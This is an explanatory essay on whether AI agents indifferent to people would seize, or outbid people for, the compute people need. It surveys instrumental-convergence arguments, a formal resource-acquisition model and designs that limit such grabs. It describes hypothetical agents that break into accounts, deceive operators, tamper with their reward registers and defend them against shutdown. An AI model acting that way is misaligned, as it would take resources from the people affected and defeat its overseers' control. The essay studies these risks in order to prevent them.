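# Would AI agents that are indifferent to people take the compute people need?

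## What the question asks

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that picks actions to reach a goal. Researchers have argued since the 2000s about what a very capable agent would do to the things its goal leaves out. Most goals that a programmer can write in a line or two leave out people. For example, the goal of an agent that searches for mathematical proofs includes nothing about the hospital or the weather service whose programs run in the same data center. But all of them need computing capacity, and the data center has a limited amount. The question is whether such an agent, with no ill will towards anybody, would take capacity that people need.

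### Compute, and why two users cannot both have it

People in the field use "compute" to mean processing capacity and the chips, memory, electricity and upkeep it needs. In AI work, the most important chips are accelerators, which are designed for training and running AI models.

Copying a program costs almost nothing, but running it takes resources. Computation requires time, space and energy, as *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial* (2020) points out, and a user can trade one of these for another. For example, doubling the number of computers cuts the time of a calculation nearly, but never quite, in half, because splitting up the task adds some work.

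A hypothetical facility has 1,000 accelerators. Its operator assigns 100 of them to a proof-searching agent, and people use the other 900 for a hospital's scan analysis, a weather model and a payroll system. If the agent runs a search that needs 240,000 accelerator-hours, it takes 100 days on 100 accelerators. On all 1,000 it would take 10 days, ignoring the overhead of splitting the work. The agent would therefore finish 90 days sooner if it also had the accelerators people use.

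The hospital and the agent cannot both have the same accelerator-hour. Operators let several users share a chip by dividing its memory or making them take turns, but the users' shares never add up to more than the whole chip. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) includes the same restriction in its mathematical model of an agent that gathers resources, which must divide what it holds into non-overlapping sets, one for each part of the world in which it acts.

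Idle capacity is a partial exception. If the payroll system runs only at the end of the month, the agent can use those chips in between and return them without taking anything that people need. A conflict begins when the payroll office wants them back. So the 900 accelerators are not all equally at stake.

### Goals, means and indifference

To predict what an agent will do with an opportunity, we need a way to write down its goal. The usual tool is the utility function, which comes from economics. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk* that a utility function gives every outcome a real number representing how desirable it is. An agent with a utility function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. "Prefers" here describes which action the program selects and implies nothing about feelings.

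An agent can rarely be certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the number of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U is the utility function and EU is the expected utility, which the agent tries to maximize. Suppose nobody knows how long the search for a proof will take, and U is 1 if the agent finds one within the month and 0 otherwise. If the agent has a 20% chance of success with 100 accelerators and a 70% chance with 1,000, the expected utilities are 0.2 and 0.7. The agent picks the plan that gets it 1,000 accelerators, provided that carrying out the plan does not itself lower the chance of a proof.

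Nothing in that calculation refers to the hospital. Let x stand for what the agent's own computation produces and h for how things go for people. The agent is indifferent to people if

U(x, h) = U(x, h′) for every x and for every pair h and h′.

An AI agent is indifferent to people if its utility function does not depend on what happens to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference to a part of the world the same way, as having a utility function that does not depend on the state of that part.

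Unlike an indifferent agent, a hostile agent gains utility as people do worse, so it would accept some loss to hurt them. It might wreck the 900 accelerators. The indifferent proof-searcher gains nothing from wrecking them and could gain a good deal from using them. It would accept no loss to harm the hospital or to spare it.

An agent can be indifferent to people's accelerators without ignoring them, and the worry depends on this distinction. The state of those accelerators is not part of the agent's utility function, but the agent still considers it when planning because the accelerators could change x. For this reason, *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked, argues that indifference to the operators' goals is enough to give a system incentives to compete with its operators or exploit them, even if it has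 no antisocial goal.

Getting more accelerators would be an instrumental goal for this agent, one it pursues only because it helps achieve what it finally values. An instrumental goal can be very different from the final one. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore acquires subgoals of getting more of both, which it could achieve by breaking into computers and robbing banks.

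When other people hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to take them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. His list combines two cases that a judge has to keep apart. Seizure is capture without the owner's consent, as when the agent breaks into the hospital's account and runs its own search there. Consent gained by deceiving the owner doesn't count, so manipulation of that sort is also seizure. Outbidding is capture by paying more than people can or will pay. For example, the agent, or whoever runs it, offers the operator a higher rent for the 900 accelerators, the operator accepts, and the hospital has to look elsewhere. The hospital loses its capacity even though nobody breaks a law and the owner is better off.

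Passwords, guards and courts can stop an agent from seizing compute, but not from outbidding people for it. Its ability to outbid them depends on its budget, its rivals' budgets and the supply of chips. An argument that agents will not steal compute therefore leaves open whether they will outbid people.

### Where the worry came from

In the best-known early version of the question, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated about a machine that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof more efficiently.

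Benson-Tilsen and Soares take the story from the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, says the idea "possibly" came from Minsky. In the wiki's version, the machine turns the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Neither version gives the machine any reason to dislike people, but both assume that it can do what the story describes and that there is no way to reach a proof with fewer resources.

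Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He reasons that systems that seek goals will model their own operation and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will spell out their goals as utility functions and come close to rational economic behaviour. They will then protect those utility functions from change, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In his talk on the paper, Omohundro names the resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He says that having more of them helps with almost any goal, and that the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them.

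The argument relies heavily on the step from "a program with a goal" to "an agent that maximizes a utility function". Omohundro supports this step with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and other people can exploit the inconsistency for money. He grants that economic competition and evolution correct only the flaws that competitors are exploiting at the time, but he thinks a system that examines its own design would remove every flaw it easily could. That is plausible if the system can easily rewrite itself, and much less certain otherwise.

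Omohundro later argued that an agent does better to acquire resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. On this reasoning, the proof-searcher could have reason to take accelerators from the 900 before its search needs them. He also expects agents to improve their algorithms, because an improvement takes a one-time effort and helps for as long as the system runs. It is unclear whether this would make the proof-searcher more or less likely to take accelerators. A better algorithm lets it do more with its own 100, which may be all it needs. But if its goal sets no limit on the number of proofs, a better algorithm makes each additional accelerator more productive and so more worth having.

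In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is acquiring resources, including computational resources, which an agent could use to run faster and for longer. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

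Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, applies to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rival or opposition. Other agents may often find that acquiring resources is not worth the effort if they lack the technology to do it easily, and the same may be true if they compete with others of similar power. Bostrom also doubts how strongly agents are pushed towards perfect consistency, because an agent whose probability estimates are slightly inconsistent has little to lose if nobody offers it bets that exploit the inconsistency.

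A program with 100 accelerators, an operator above it and paying neighbours is far from being a singleton. The thesis implies only that such a program has a reason to want more compute. Whether that reason outweighs the drawbacks depends on the situation, and Bostrom's wording allows for that. His paper also contains the most exact statement of the danger. An agent that calculates pi may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more decimals, but would turn on people if it expected more decimals from destroying them.

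### Early objections

Critics have challenged different parts of the argument. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that resources are too abundant to fight over, because AIs will have the entire universe to expand into and will leave the Earth behind. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary, J. Storrs Hall expects powerful systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade with people, and Mark Waser argues that nearly every intelligent system has reason to seek cooperation.

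The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, sees no reason to expect conflict. He writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who fear conquest by machines are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto them. He also considers a system so good at commandeering energy that it endangers people, and answers that AI progresses slowly enough for engineers to build in safeguards as they develop it.

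The first part of Pinker's case is a weaker objection than it appears. His claim that goals are separate from intelligence restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and the proof-searcher could use 900 more accelerators without wanting to dominate anyone. His point about safeguards is a real objection, but it depends on forecasts about the pace of AI progress and the diligence of engineers. It also applies far more to agents seizing compute than to agents outbidding people for it, since few engineers would consider a higher bid a fault to guard against.

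### What a judge has to settle

These disputes leave several separate questions about the agent in the facility, and some answers can settle the matter early. If extra accelerators add nothing to what the agent values, their price is irrelevant. But learning that the agent would value more compute settles little until we know what the alternatives cost.

1. What exactly does the agent's objective count, and does it ever reach a point where more compute adds nothing?
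2. Does it pay the agent to take resources from a part of the world that it ignores? The 2016 model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives conditions under which it does.
3. If nobody knows the objective, can one still say that most possible objectives would favour taking? Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is among those who have tested this with formal tools.
4. What does taking the 900 accelerators cost, compared with renting them, trading for them or finding capacity elsewhere?
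5. Does the agent depend on the people it would displace, for instance those who repair its hardware and keep the power on?
6. If nobody steals and everyone has to pay, who gets the accelerators when there are too few?
7. Do the agents that exist now behave as the argument predicts?

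## Stating what the agent's objective counts

Three different agents fit the description of a proof-searcher whose objective ignores everything outside its own computation. They would treat other people's accelerators differently, so a judge has to know which one is in the facility.

The phrase may mean only that the agent is indifferent to people, in which case it can still value other things. For example, an agent whose objective counts only the paperclips in a warehouse on another continent is indifferent to the hospital.

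In a stricter sense, the phrase may mean that the agent's utility depends only on what its own computation produces, such as a proof or the number in its reward register, the memory that holds its score. Such an agent is indifferent to the paperclips as well as to the hospital.

The phrase can also describe the agent's model of the world, which predicts the results of each action. If the model contains only the agent's own computation, the agent has no representation of the hospital. This limits what the agent can plan, whereas the utility function only determines which results it prefers.

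### Why an agent that values only a proof acts on the world

An agent that values only its own output still has reasons to act outside its own computation. For example, an agent that values only the proofs it produces can't produce any if the operator cuts the power. So it has a reason to influence the accelerators, the power supply, the operator and anything else that affects its output.

How much compute an agent needs depends partly on whether its objective counts proofs or reward. More accelerators can help it find a proof, but they cannot make a false theorem true. A reward register holds whatever number is written into it, and writing the number directly may be easier than doing the work. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment, describes an agent that people reward for putting an apricot on a plate. The agent could fool them with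 an easily made fake, or take control of the reward button or the channel that carries the reward. An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum needs almost no compute to do so, though it may need a lot to keep it there.

An agent whose world model contains only formulas and rules of inference can't plan to break into the hospital's account, because nothing in the model stands for a hospital or an account. For the same reason, it can't plan to deceive the operator or resist a shutdown. Similarly, chess programs that choose only among legal moves play far better than any person but never try to tamper with the opponent's computer.

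However, such an agent can still unknowingly use up people's compute. Suppose the proof-searcher can start extra copies of its search, and the facility's scheduling software gives each copy a free accelerator. In the agent's model, starting a copy only increases the number of formulas it checks per second, so it starts as many as it can. When the payroll office needs accelerators at the end of the month, none are free. A fixed quota would prevent this. The agent could not plan a way around a quota that its model does not contain, though an agent that models the scheduler could.

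A narrow model may also broaden if the agent learns from experience. For example, the agent can notice that its search slows down at the end of every month, and it will predict its progress better once its model includes the cause. The designers therefore have to restrict what the model can come to represent, which is harder than starting with a model that represents only formulas.

### Whether more compute keeps raising the score

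If the agent does model the facility, its gain from the other 900 accelerators depends on how its score rises with how many it runs.

In the simplest case, the agent gets one point for each accelerator. The thousandth is worth as much as the first, so the agent gains 900 points by taking the 900 that people use. It would gain just as much per chip from the next facility, because under this objective more compute always adds points.

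A task with an end is different, because extra accelerators may add nothing. Suppose the agent running the search that needs 240,000 accelerator-hours gets a single point once a proof exists, no matter when. The point is worth the same on day 100 as on day 10, so the extra 900 accelerators add nothing. But if the proof has to be ready within 30 days, the agent needs 334 accelerators, which is 234 more than it has, and the other 666 are still worthless to it. An agent that values an earlier proof more would have a use for more accelerators even without a deadline.

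In most real searches, nobody knows in advance how much work is needed. Suppose the chance of finding a proof with x accelerators is 1 − e^(−x/200), and the agent gets one point for success.

| Accelerators | One point each | Known search, no deadline | Known search, 30 days | Uncertain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 39.3% |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 63.2% |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 | 86.5% |
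| 900 | 900 | 1 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 99.3% |

In the uncertain search, each additional 100 accelerators removes about 39% of the remaining chance of failure. Going from 100 to 200 adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, but 900 to 1,000 adds only 0.4. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that gave up nothing by taking the last 100 would still take them.

The result changes if taking each extra 100 accelerators also lowers the agent's chance of success by one percentage point, perhaps because the operator becomes more likely to stop the search. The agent would still go from 700 to 800, which adds 1.2 points, but it would stop there and leave 200 for people, because going to 900 adds only 0.7. If each step instead lowered its chance by 25 points, the agent would never go beyond its own 100. Diminishing returns therefore protect people only if taking more also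 has some downside for the agent, and how much they protect depends on the size of that downside.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that developers train AI systems to place diminishing value on additional resources such as money and compute. Ideally, the systems would have the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how quickly the value of more wealth falls. This function has the same shape as the success curve of the uncertain search.

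An agent with this utility function would often prefer a modest payment to a gamble on getting everything. In Forethought's example, α is 0.01 per dollar, and the agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. The rebellion is worth 0.5 × 1, and a promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so the payment becomes the better choice at about $394. If α is 0.000001, the payment has to be about $3.94 million.

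Forethought grants that the deal fails if the agent is more confident of winning than of being paid. An agent that is too averse to risk may also prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of $394. This second failure is especially relevant to compute, because an agent can take a few chips at a time with little risk. Forethought only sketches how developers might train the preferences the deal depends on, and expects a loose approximation to be good enough.

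### Making sure of a finite target

Bostrom argued that giving an agent a limited goal may not solve the problem, because the agent may not stop once it has reached its target. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there really are ten to doing nothing. The agent could go on building equipment to check the count, to people's detriment.

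The proof-searcher could do the same. Suppose it has found a proof and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof contains an error. Checking raises its expected score only if it can repair the errors it finds, so suppose it can. A check that catches 99% of errors then raises the chance of a valid proof by 0.00099. A second such check adds about 0.00001, and a third adds a hundredth of that. Each further check still raises the expected score slightly, so an agent that loses nothing by checking always has a reason to check again.

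However, all the checks together can never add more than 0.001, because the agent's doubt was only 0.001 to begin with. So the agent would reject any plan with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a valid proof. Taking a hospital's accelerators could easily provoke the operator into wiping the agent's storage, including the proof. Bostrom's argument is therefore sound for compute that is free and safe to take, such as idle chips, and for an agent so powerful that nobody can respond. If the agent is weak, it has very little reason to take anything that people would defend.

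A time limit also helps. If the goal is a valid proof by midnight on Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can change whether it succeeded. It could still use every available chip on Friday evening to check the proof. "As soon as possible" does not set such a limit, because repairing the proof late would still be better than leaving it wrong.

### An agent that protects its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that pursues reward would have a similar problem on a much larger scale. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called the reward and learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time.

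Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article published by The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. Its observations so far are consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera records. A rational agent would test which is right if it could do so with little effort, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent works to maximize the number the camera records, regardless of the state of the world.

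In the facility, the operators might send the proof-searcher a reward of 1 each day that it delivers a useful result. If it overwrites its reward register even once and finds that the new number counts as reward, it learns that it doesn't need proofs to be rewarded. Its best plan is then to set the register to 1 and keep it there. A chip failure, a power cut or a suspicious operator could lower the number, so the agent has a use for spare hardware, generators and defenses. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera, so people would have to compete with the agent for all usable energy. According to a University of Oxford news item, this would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

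The argument relies on six assumptions about an advanced agent:

1. It can think of explanations for where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. It can test the competing explanations at little cost.
5. With enough possible actions, there is some way for it to take control of its reward.
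6. It would beat people in a contest over that control.

Some researchers reject the idea behind the first assumption, that the agent is trying to get reward at all. They say rewards shape a program during training, but the trained program may pursue something else, much as most people don't organize their lives around getting dopamine. Defenders of the argument imagine an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score and then do that. This is a good reply for agents that have to learn new tasks from reward as they go, but it doesn't show that an agent trained mostly on proofs would apply the same habit to its own register.

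The third assumption is also doubtful for a narrow agent. If the proof-searcher has only dealt with formulas, "valid proofs bring reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a memory cell in a particular building. An agent that repairs servers or negotiates contracts already has to model buildings and computers, so the explanation with the memory cell adds little complexity to its model.

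The fourth assumption fails if the agent stops receiving rewards once the operators put it to work, since it then has no test to run. Some danger remains, because an agent that still thinks either explanation might be right would do best by serving both, which could include some effort to protect the register.

The last two assumptions fail most clearly for the proof-searcher. A program with 100 accelerators and an operator who can unplug it has no obvious way to win a contest against everybody else, and trying would put its reward at risk. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the underlying incentive as one to gain arbitrary power to intervene in the reward, but an agent can have that incentive and still lack the means to act on it.

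The claim about "every joule" also assumes that nothing offsets the shrinking benefit of more protection. As in the uncertain search, the gains fall but stay positive, so even a small drawback would eventually outweigh them and make the agent stop. For example, a larger fortress might have more parts that can fail, or it might attract more attacks. The conclusion is most plausible for an agent that has already defeated all opposition and plans over a very long time.

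### Designs that weaken the demand

Several proposed designs would give an agent less reason to take compute. One is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. In the uncertain search, the proof-searcher can reach a level of 39% with its own 100 accelerators but needs 600 to reach 95%. The operators give up any chance of success above the level they set.

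A satisficer is indifferent between using only the compute it needs and taking more. A plan to seize all 1,000 accelerators and a plan to stay within the agent's own 100 both pass the 39% test. MIRI also points out that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a set level.

The MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizing as a more careful version of the idea. The designers start with a distribution over plans, for example how often people would choose each one. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the best 10% or 1%. If people would almost never choose to seize accelerators or build a maximizer, the agent is unlikely to do either.

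Taylor showed that an agent that samples from the best 10% of plans causes at most 10 times the expected harm of one that samples from the original distribution, because discarding the other 90% makes each remaining plan at most 10 times as likely. For the best 1%, the limit is 100 times. So if people would choose to seize compute once in 10,000 decisions, an agent that samples from the best 1% of their plans would do so at most once in 100.

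A 1-in-100 chance of a seizure is still too high if the agent decides again every day. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one seizure could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the people it imitates. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results. The protection also depends heavily on the original distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which a seizure is no rarer than any other plan.

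Starting from what people do also has a weakness, because companies rent more computing capacity all the time, and a quantilizer that imitates them would treat outbidding the hospital as normal. It is also unclear how to build one. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one of the researchers behind the risk-aversion proposal calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

The same idea can help an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that first visits every situation it can reach and then picks at random among those where the observed reward was high enough. Suppose 100 situations really deserve a high reward, and 5 others show an even higher one because the signal is corrupt. A maximizer chooses one of the 5, while the quantilizing agent does so less than 5% of the time. The drawback is that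 it may choose a situation that is merely good. The method also works badly if corrupt situations are common, and visiting every situation once is dangerous if one of them is a break-in.

An agent that counts only what happens in the next 24 hours gains nothing from a capture that takes 30 hours to prepare. But if it can get the 900 accelerators with two hours of work, it has them for the remaining 22 hours, which adds 19,800 accelerator-hours to the 2,400 it would get from its own 100. A short horizon protects people only if it is shorter than the time a capture takes, and requesting more machines from a cloud provider can take minutes.

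Operators who use a short horizon also give up long projects. The agent has no reason to begin a 100-day search that brings no reward on the first day. Operators could reward each step separately and have a supervisor judge whether it makes sense for the long term, but the result is only as good as the supervisor's judgement. It would be safer, but much less convenient, to seal the agent and its operator in a room for the whole period over which the agent counts reward, so that nothing it does outside can affect its reward before the period ends.

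Designers can also give the agent preferences over its actions as well as over results, since a utility function can depend on the whole history of what an agent does. They could score the proof-searcher normally if it uses only accelerators the operator has assigned to it, and give it zero otherwise. It would still be indifferent to the hospital, but seizing the hospital's accelerators would reduce its score to zero. The drawback is that the rule may also forbid useful actions, such as borrowing a chip that nobody needs that night.

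The rule is hard to state. If it covers only what the agent runs itself, the agent could write a separate program to take the accelerators or persuade a person to do it. If it refers to what the operator has assigned, the agent could deceive the operator into assigning more. The agent could also pay for more accelerators without breaking either version. If the rule is to minimize the total number of violations over time, following it could even mean committing one violation now to prevent several later, so the rule has to apply to each action as the agent chooses it. Developers also often find it easier to grade a result than every step that led to it.

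Hobson's forum post *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* tries to remove instrumental goals altogether. Acquiring compute is an instrumental goal because we can predict that an agent will do it without knowing what the agent finally values. Hobson's design makes that kind of prediction impossible. The designer chooses a distribution g over possible utility functions and a distribution h over actions. The agent's rule f, which gives the probability of each action a for each utility function u, then has to satisfy

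Σ g(u) × f(a | u) = h(a) for every action a,

where the sum runs over all the utility functions. Within that limit, the agent maximizes expected utility. Somebody who doesn't know its goal can predict its action no better than by looking at h.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, and h gives "take the 900 accelerators" a probability of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary maximizer might take them under nearly every goal. Under Hobson's condition, the probability must average 1 in 1,000 across the goals. But the agent could still meet that average by taking the accelerators with certainty under one goal and never under the other 999. That one goal could be proof-searching. How the designer scales the utility functions against each other can affect which goal it is, a weakness that a commenter raised.

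Hobson calls the design unworkable, partly because it needs infinite compute. He also thinks running it many times with the same goal may be unsafe, since the outputs could together form the code of a maximizer. Permitting a few harmless instrumental actions is also hard, although programmers could work around this by giving a robot fixed routines for walking and picking things up. Another commenter worried that the agent would be a "sponge", a system that is safe because it does nothing useful. Hobson answered that the agent can still do a little, such as choosing between two plans.

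## Testing whether it pays to take what the agent ignores

Suppose the proof-searcher has none of these restraints and is indifferent to the other 900 accelerators. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model to test whether such an agent would leave alone the things it is indifferent to.

### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the world into n regions. At each step, region i is in some state sᵢ, the agent picks an action aᵢ for that region, and a fixed rule Tᵢ gives the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ). In the facility, one region could be the proof search, and another could be the 900 accelerators together with the people's programs running on them.

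The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it can divide all or part of the pool among the regions. The resources Rᵢ that it commits to region i determine which actions it can take there. It can always halt, which takes no resources. After the action, the agent gets back resources Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ). Its next pool contains what it got back and what it had left uncommitted. Resources include techniques as well as physical things, so the model can represent an agent that has to learn how to make chips before it can turn sand into chips.

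A plan lists the agent's actions and allocations for every step until it halts, and a plan is feasible if the agent always has the resources that its next actions require. The agent judges a plan only by the final state of the world, and each region has its own term in the score:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out an optimal plan, meaning a feasible plan with the highest score. Several plans may tie. If the agent is indifferent to region i, Uᵢ adds the same constant to every plan's score, so it can't affect which plans are optimal. Anything the agent does in region i is therefore purely instrumental.

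The theorems depend on whether the agent gets anything new out of a region. An action is null if it doesn't:

Gᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ

An action is null if it returns only resources the agent put in, and non-null if it returns at least one other resource. For example, if the proof-searcher uses two of its own accelerators to scan the hospital's network and gets back only those two, the action is null. If it also gets control of a third accelerator, the action is non-null.

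A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region in which every action returns all the resources it borrowed and at least one action is non-null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that borrows nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects such as solar panels, which take energy to build and later give back more. But their formal definition requires each action to return what it borrowed within the same step, so solar panels qualify only if a step is long enough for them to give back the energy used to build them.

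A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the rest of the world if it borrows only resources that the plan doesn't use in other regions.

### Some optimal plans, or all of them

Lemma 1 shows that a compatible cheap lunch never costs an indifferent agent anything. Let b be a feasible plan with only null actions in region i, and let c be the same plan with a compatible cheap lunch added in region i. Then c is also feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region i,

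U(c) = U(b).

The proof compares the agent's resource pools under plans b and c, which start out equal, step by step. The lunch uses only resources that b leaves over and then returns them, while the null actions in b add no resources. So at every step the pool under c contains everything in the pool under b, and the agent can still take every action that b requires in the other regions. Those regions end up in the same states under both plans, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends up.

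Theorem 1 follows immediately. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan, then some optimal plan includes a non-null action in the ignored region. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so its existence is enough, whatever the agent values elsewhere.

The word "some" limits what Theorem 1 can predict. An agent that gains nothing from the hospital's accelerators may have one optimal plan that takes them and another that leaves them, and the theorem doesn't determine which the agent picks. But the theorem does make it harder to prove that the agent will leave the region alone, because the proof has to rule out every compatible cheap lunch there.

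Theorem 2 is stronger because it adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let u be the highest score the agent can get from the other regions without new resources from region i. Suppose a plan b for the other regions would need extra resources, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies them in time. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

U(b) > u,

then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i. To see why, let k be the constant value of Uᵢ. The agent can combine b with the lunch and score U(b) + k. A plan with only null actions in region i gets no new resources there, so it scores at most u + k. That is lower, so no such plan can be optimal.

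Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let D be the difference between the agent's highest and lowest possible values for the region. If the other conditions hold and

U(b) > u + D,

every optimal plan still includes a non-null action there. The proof assumes the worst for the lunch, which is that it leaves the region in the state the agent likes least, while the alternative leaves it in the state the agent likes most. The alternative is then ahead by D in region i. But the lunch plan gains more than D in the other regions, so it still wins.

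### The Bit Universe

The theorems do not establish how much the agent takes, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one cell per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Burning takes no resources, so every 0 or 1 is a free lunch.

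Suppose the ignored region holds (0, 1, 1) and the valued region holds (0, 0, 0). The agent gets one point for each 1 in the valued region.

If the agent leaves the ignored region alone, it has to get its energy from the valued region. It burns one 0 and uses the energy to flip another to 1. Burning the last 0 too would gain it nothing, because there would be no 0 left to flip. The final state is (X, 1, 0) or (X, 1, X), and the score is 1 either way.

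If the agent burns all three cells of the ignored region, it gets three units of energy, flips all three valued cells and scores 3. It burns the two 1s as readily as the 0, since they hold the same energy and it has no use for the pattern. Burning only two cells gives at most 2 points, so the agent has to burn all three to reach the maximum.

An agent that cares a little about the first region might give each 1 there a weight of 0.25. Its best alternative to burning all three cells there is to burn only the 0 and keep the two 1s, which are worth 0.5 points. This leaves it with one unit of energy. It burns one valued 0 for a second unit and uses the two units to flip the other two, which adds 2 points. The total of 2.5 is less than the 3 points it gets by burning all three cells in the first region, so the agent burns all three.

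The table gives the best score for four choices in the first region at several weights. The other combinations, such as burning a 1 but not the 0, never beat these.

| Cells burned in the first region | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.75 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Only the 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| The 0 and one 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

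The two 1s survive once the weight exceeds 0.5. The agent keeps burning the 0 until the weight reaches 1, and above that it spends energy to turn the 0 into a 1. So even an agent that cares a great deal changes the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that if the people who live in the region want something other than as many 1s as possible, a caring agent may fail them as badly as an indifferent one.

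Whether the agent burns a cell also depends on what else it could burn. In another of their examples, the agent would burn a 1 in a region with a low weight to set a 0 in a region with a high weight. But if a third region with a weight in between holds a 0, the agent does better to burn that 0 and keep the 1. So spare capacity elsewhere can protect something the agent cares about only slightly.

### How little the theorems require the agent to take

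Theorem 2 proves only that the agent takes at least one non-null action in the ignored region, which may yield a single new resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show near-total stripping in the Bit Universe, under a further condition. If the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the cells of the ignored region, or all but one, because the agent then has a use for nearly all the energy it can get.

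Without that condition, the agent may need little of the ignored region. Suppose the valued region starts as (1, 1, 0). The agent scores 2 if it leaves the ignored region alone and 3 if it burns one cell there. Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal plan burns at least one ignored cell. But burning the other two cells adds nothing to the score, so some optimal plans leave them and others burn them. Which plan the agent chooses depends on how it breaks ties, which the model doesn't specify.

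*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) draws a similar distinction between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that an agent would do the first don't show that it would do the second. Thorstad points out that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The proof-searcher values none of those things, so this reason for restraint doesn't apply to it. The remaining question is how much power it would pursue, which depends on how much compute its objective can use.

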